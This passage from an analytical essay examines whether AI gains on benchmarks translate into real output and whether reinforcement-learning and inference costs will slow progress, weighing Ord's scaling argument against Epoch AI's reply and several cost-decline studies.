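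Writing code is only part of making a product, which could explain much of this difference. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and make sure it works with everything else. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%, and leaves the other work unchanged. If coding takes up a share s of the work on a release, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8).

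This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%, so the two findings are compatible if coding makes up a little over a third of the work. The calculation treats 180% as typical, although it is the top of a range. Like Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, it also assumes that a unit of coding activity is worth as much as before.

The lack of extra downloads has other possible causes. People have only so much use for new software, and users can take a long time to find a new product. The additional releases may also be less useful than the ones developers would have made anyway. A benchmark avoids these questions because its tasks come from changes that a project's maintainers had already judged worth making. The agent starts after someone has identified the problem, and it finishes when the tests pass.

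Research requires even more of these decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge other answers strictly. Still, in both cases, better programming alone was not enough to produce acceptable research.

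Real output may also lag behind benchmarks because people take time to change how they work. A laboratory can test a new model the day it is ready, but a company has to adopt it, learn which tasks to give it and finish a project before any software release appears in the data. Some of the gap could therefore close without further progress in the models. The part that comes from the difficulty of choosing and judging work will probably last longer, because those skills are as hard to train as choosing questions in mathematics.

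## Whether training and running costs will slow the gains

Reasoning models improved quickly while developers were spending very little on the training that produced them. Developers could multiply that spending many times without much effect on their budgets, and could let models write longer answers because each answer still cost little. Neither training spending nor answer length can keep growing at the same rate forever. Researchers disagree about how soon costs will slow progress and how much falling prices will help.

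### Why the first tenfold increases were nearly free

Suppose a developer uses an amount of compute P for pre-training and a fraction r of that for reinforcement learning, so the total is P × (1 + r). If the developer does ten times as much reinforcement learning and leaves pre-training alone, the total grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

When r is 1%, the factor is 1.10/1.01, or about 1.09, so the whole training run needs about 9% more compute. When reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, the factor is 11/2, or 5.5.

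| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 P | 1.10 P | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 P | 2.00 P | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 P | 11.00 P | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 P | 101.00 P | 9.2 |

A developer that starts by using 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can do 100 times as much reinforcement learning and only double its total training compute. The next tenfold increase requires far more compute than everything before it.

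People first used this argument to predict rapid progress. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to increase that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. An Epoch AI article from early 2025 likewise predicted much better results soon, because DeepSeek had apparently spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training.

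How much room remained depended on r, which few companies disclosed. In May 2025, Epoch AI put r at about 20% for R1. Khatri and colleagues later gave 3.75% for R1-Zero. Raising r tenfold multiplies total compute by 2.5 if r starts at 20%, but only by 1.3 if it starts at 3.75%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 with an r below 1%, but it had first learned to imitate R1's answers, so its low r is weak evidence of what a frontier model needs.

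In May 2025, Epoch AI used the same argument to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in about four months, while total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, or 250 times as much as the total. If it started at a hundredth of the total, it would catch up in about ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, and the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

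### What OpenAI's charts imply

A slowdown in compute growth matters less if each increase brings a large gain. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning brings small gains for the compute it takes. His main evidence was the pair of charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME over what seems to be about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

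The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten in compute. By this reading, a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning by k gives about the same gain as multiplying inference by √k, so ten times as much training helps about as much as making answers roughly three times as long.

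The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute rises by four powers of ten, which implies about 7,400 times as much for the same gain. A small change in the slope changes the compute estimate a lot, but even 4,300 times is far more than 100 times.

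The threefold reduction in tokens from o1 to o3 also matches what his rule predicts for ten times as much reinforcement learning. The similar reduction from o3 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the rule, because OpenAI had not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

The cheaper way to improve a model depends on how much of its training budget already goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model and another $100 million to run it over its lifetime. By Ord's rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as answers three times as long. Longer answers would cost an extra $200 million. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, the extra training costs only about $9 million. If it already costs as much as pre-training, the extra training costs $450 million, so longer answers are cheaper.

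That comparison also depends on how much people use the model. In the second case, extra training is still cheaper if running the model costs more than 2.25 times as much as training it. A company with a very popular model may therefore have good reason to keep increasing reinforcement learning after the cheap increases have run out.

Ord thought reinforcement learning could not be scaled up cheaply for much longer. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level. Another tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but he expected it to be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Most further gains from this kind of training would then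 require longer answers, which would raise running costs.

He also estimated the compute needed to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He equated that improvement with 1,000 times as much inference compute, and therefore with a million times as much reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of 200,000 chips with five data centres of the original size.

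This estimate is much less certain than the comparison between the two charts. Ord cites Jones as one source for the factor of 1,000, but Jones found that in Hex, 10 times as much training was worth 15 times as much search. At that rate, the factor is 225 for 100 times as much training, and about 50,000 for reinforcement learning. That increase is still far out of reach, but it is a twentieth of Ord's figure.

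### Epoch AI's reply

Ord published his argument without peer review, but Epoch AI replied to it in detail in February 2026. Epoch AI accepted that when a model can solve a task with enough tokens, running more inference often takes less compute than doing more reinforcement learning. It even suggested that Ord may have underestimated inference, because his figures mostly leave out methods such as best-of-N sampling.

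Its main objection to the factor of 10,000 is that the data are too limited. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a chart from Khatri and colleagues in which their method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100, making reinforcement learning as effective as inference. Khatri and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, though, and a steeper curve may still level off. Their results show how easily the ratio can change, but they do not provide a better estimate for frontier models.

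OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI thinks laboratories have probably improved it considerably since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. If so, the charts for o1 and o3 show how an early version of the method performed.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total running cost fell only to about a third over those eight months. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year.

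Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls, in general, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years. Developers can lower costs by training smaller models on the answers of larger ones, writing more efficient software, using better chips and teaching models to reason more briefly.

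The fall in the cost of a given level of performance may be less impressive outside benchmarks, because small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be less reliable elsewhere. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will never have strong general abilities, which would limit how cheap models with those abilities can become.

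This answers Ord only in part, because he was writing about the cost of new abilities and Epoch AI about the cost of existing ones. Suppose next year's best result would cost 30 times as much as today's best at current inference prices, but those prices fall tenfold each year. The new result would then cost three times as much as today's best when it first appears, and 0.3 times as much a year later. Rising costs would affect people who need the best available model, but those who can wait would pay less each year for the same result.

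### What the same score costs now

Epoch AI followed its reply with a larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), of the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. By this measure, the price is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

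Roodman and Bye give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model reached it for about 30 cents a question. They call the model o3, but the release date they give, 31 January, is that of the smaller o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold fall in cost, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This case is extreme, since at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

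The average also does not show that the decline slowed. Costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first (75 times a year) but by only 32% a quarter two years later (less than 5 times a year), according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. On some tasks, costs stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. A task that a company cannot afford today will therefore not necessarily be 13 times cheaper next year.

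Results on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the visual puzzles on which o3 did so well, show how far the cost of similar performance can fall and how hard the fall is to measure. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% in its cheaper setting. A year later, GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at $0.67 a task, according to AIgazine, which puts o3's cost at $200 a task and reports a 300-fold improvement.

But OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so its price is a guess. ARC Prize first put the cost at $27 a task, in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The later $200 estimate used the prices of another model, o1-pro, as Data Phoenix explains. With the $27 figure, the cost fell 40-fold instead of 300-fold.

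The same uncertainty affects o3's more expensive setting, which used about 172 times as much compute. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of that setting's 88% score at roughly $4,500 a task, which matches the $27 estimate for the cheaper setting. The $200 estimate would make it more than $34,000. Comparisons that use $200 for the cheaper setting and $4,500 for the more expensive one are therefore inconsistent.

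Even the smaller fall in cost made the models cheaper than people on these tasks. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, so o3 cost at least five times what a person did and GPT-5.1 about an eighth. But these puzzles were a prominent target for developers, and a 40-fold fall in a year is well above Roodman's average for other benchmarks.

### Why the best results became more expensive

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

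One study estimated how fast costs fall by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. Its estimates are lower than those from studies of the price per token alone, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes many more of them. An older study of that kind by Epoch AI found prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

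The estimates vary widely by task. Among models that offered the best value when they were released, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on mock AIME problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated factor was 4.7, but the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. This difference fits the slowdown in Roodman's data if prices fall fastest soon after models first reach a score.

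Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress depended on higher spending. They fitted

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × t + c × ln(price),

where s is a model's score, t is time in years and b is the yearly progress at constant cost. Without the price term, b was 1.30 for the best-value models on GPQA Diamond. With it, b fell to 0.68. About half of the progress on that benchmark therefore went together with higher spending. The fall in b was much smaller for mathematics (from 2.6 to 2.2) and for software (from 1.1 to 0.89).

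For models that set records on GPQA Diamond, however, adding the price made no difference to b, but there were only seven such models, too few to separate the effect of time from that of price. The "half" is also an association, since models that cost more to run may have been better for other reasons.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A price can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's 22%. Changes this fast probably come more from pricing decisions than from better models.

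Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall by asking a different question. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's ability from many benchmarks, then fitted

ln(price per token) = a + b × ability + d,

where d is a separate value for each month. The change in d shows how prices moved for models of equal ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, they fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the benefit came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price, so a customer had to switch models to get it. The whole decline came in 2025, and the estimate for the first seven months of 2026 shows no further fall.

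A fall of 40% a year is less than a twofold drop, while Roodman's is thirteenfold. Zhu averages over all the models in his data, while Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a score. This explains only a little of the gap, because the prices of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by just 37% to 57% a year. Another likely reason is that newer models need fewer tokens for the same question. For example, GPT-5.2's result on FrontierMath cost less than o4-mini's, even though its tokens cost more.

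Customers ultimately care about the price of a finished task, and the evidence on that price is the weakest. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, included a result for price per task, but he withdrew it in November. He had token counts only from one point in the summer of 2026 and had applied them to all the earlier months. One of the revised estimates is a rise of about 36% a year, with an interval from a fall of almost half to a fourfold increase. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI study. They neither confirm nor contradict Roodman's result.

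A shortage of chips for running models could also slow progress. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, even with no new users, it would take about two years to give every user 20 times as many tokens from the same models, and about three years to give them 100 times as many. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May that demand for tokens was already growing much faster than supply. A laboratory can still give its best model a huge computing budget for a few important problems, so a shortage would limit ordinary use before it limited record scores.

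### How the forecasts have fared

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that if compute for reinforcement learning kept growing as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and progress in reasoning models might then slow. Epoch AI also said that a shortage of good training problems could slow progress earlier, while better data and algorithms could keep it going after growth in compute slowed.

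The prediction about compute may have come true early, at least at xAI, whose chart for Grok 4 appeared two months later. The predicted slowdown in progress has not appeared in Epoch AI's own index, the ECI. Epoch AI (2026) reported on 5 November that the best ECI score was still rising at the same constant rate as it had since the first reasoning models.

Six months is a short test, though. If growth had halved in May 2026, the record would have been only about 3.5 points below the trend by November, roughly the uncertainty in a single model's score. If growth had stopped, the record would have been 7 points below, which is much easier to see. The index is also based on benchmarks, which may not reflect the value of a model's work. In November, Epoch AI tried the two models at the top of the index on tasks from its own staff, and neither met its standard for an employee.

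Ord's forecast is harder to test with the ECI, because he predicted that higher scores would require far more inference, not that scores would stop rising, and the index does not hold inference constant. McFadyen and colleagues' results are more relevant, because newer models did better with the same token limits. But the newest of those models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, appeared within five months of Ord's article, and he had allowed for one more cheap jump after GPT-5. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token budget lengthened time horizons more than better models did, which fits his forecast better.

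Companies have also kept paying for increases in compute after they stopped being cheap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how much went into training. But spending on this scale could fund more pre-training and more reinforcement learning at the same time. Ord's calculation does not cover that case because it assumes a fixed pre-training run.

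New training tasks may matter as much as larger budgets. Epoch AI says much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning outside mathematics and programming. A model that has had little such training in a field can improve quickly there with little compute, as o1 did in mathematics. An index that covers many fields can therefore keep rising steadily even if returns are falling in the fields where models were trained earlier.

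The record so far therefore counts against the idea that costs would sharply slow progress by 2026. It does not refute the small-base arithmetic, which holds however the models perform, or show that Ord's exchange rate was wrong. Laboratories changed their budgets, training tasks and algorithms together, and have published too little for outsiders to tell how much each change contributed. To test Ord's exchange rate properly, a developer would have to hold the base model and tasks fixed, increase reinforcement learning and inference separately, and publish both curves with numbers on the compute axes.
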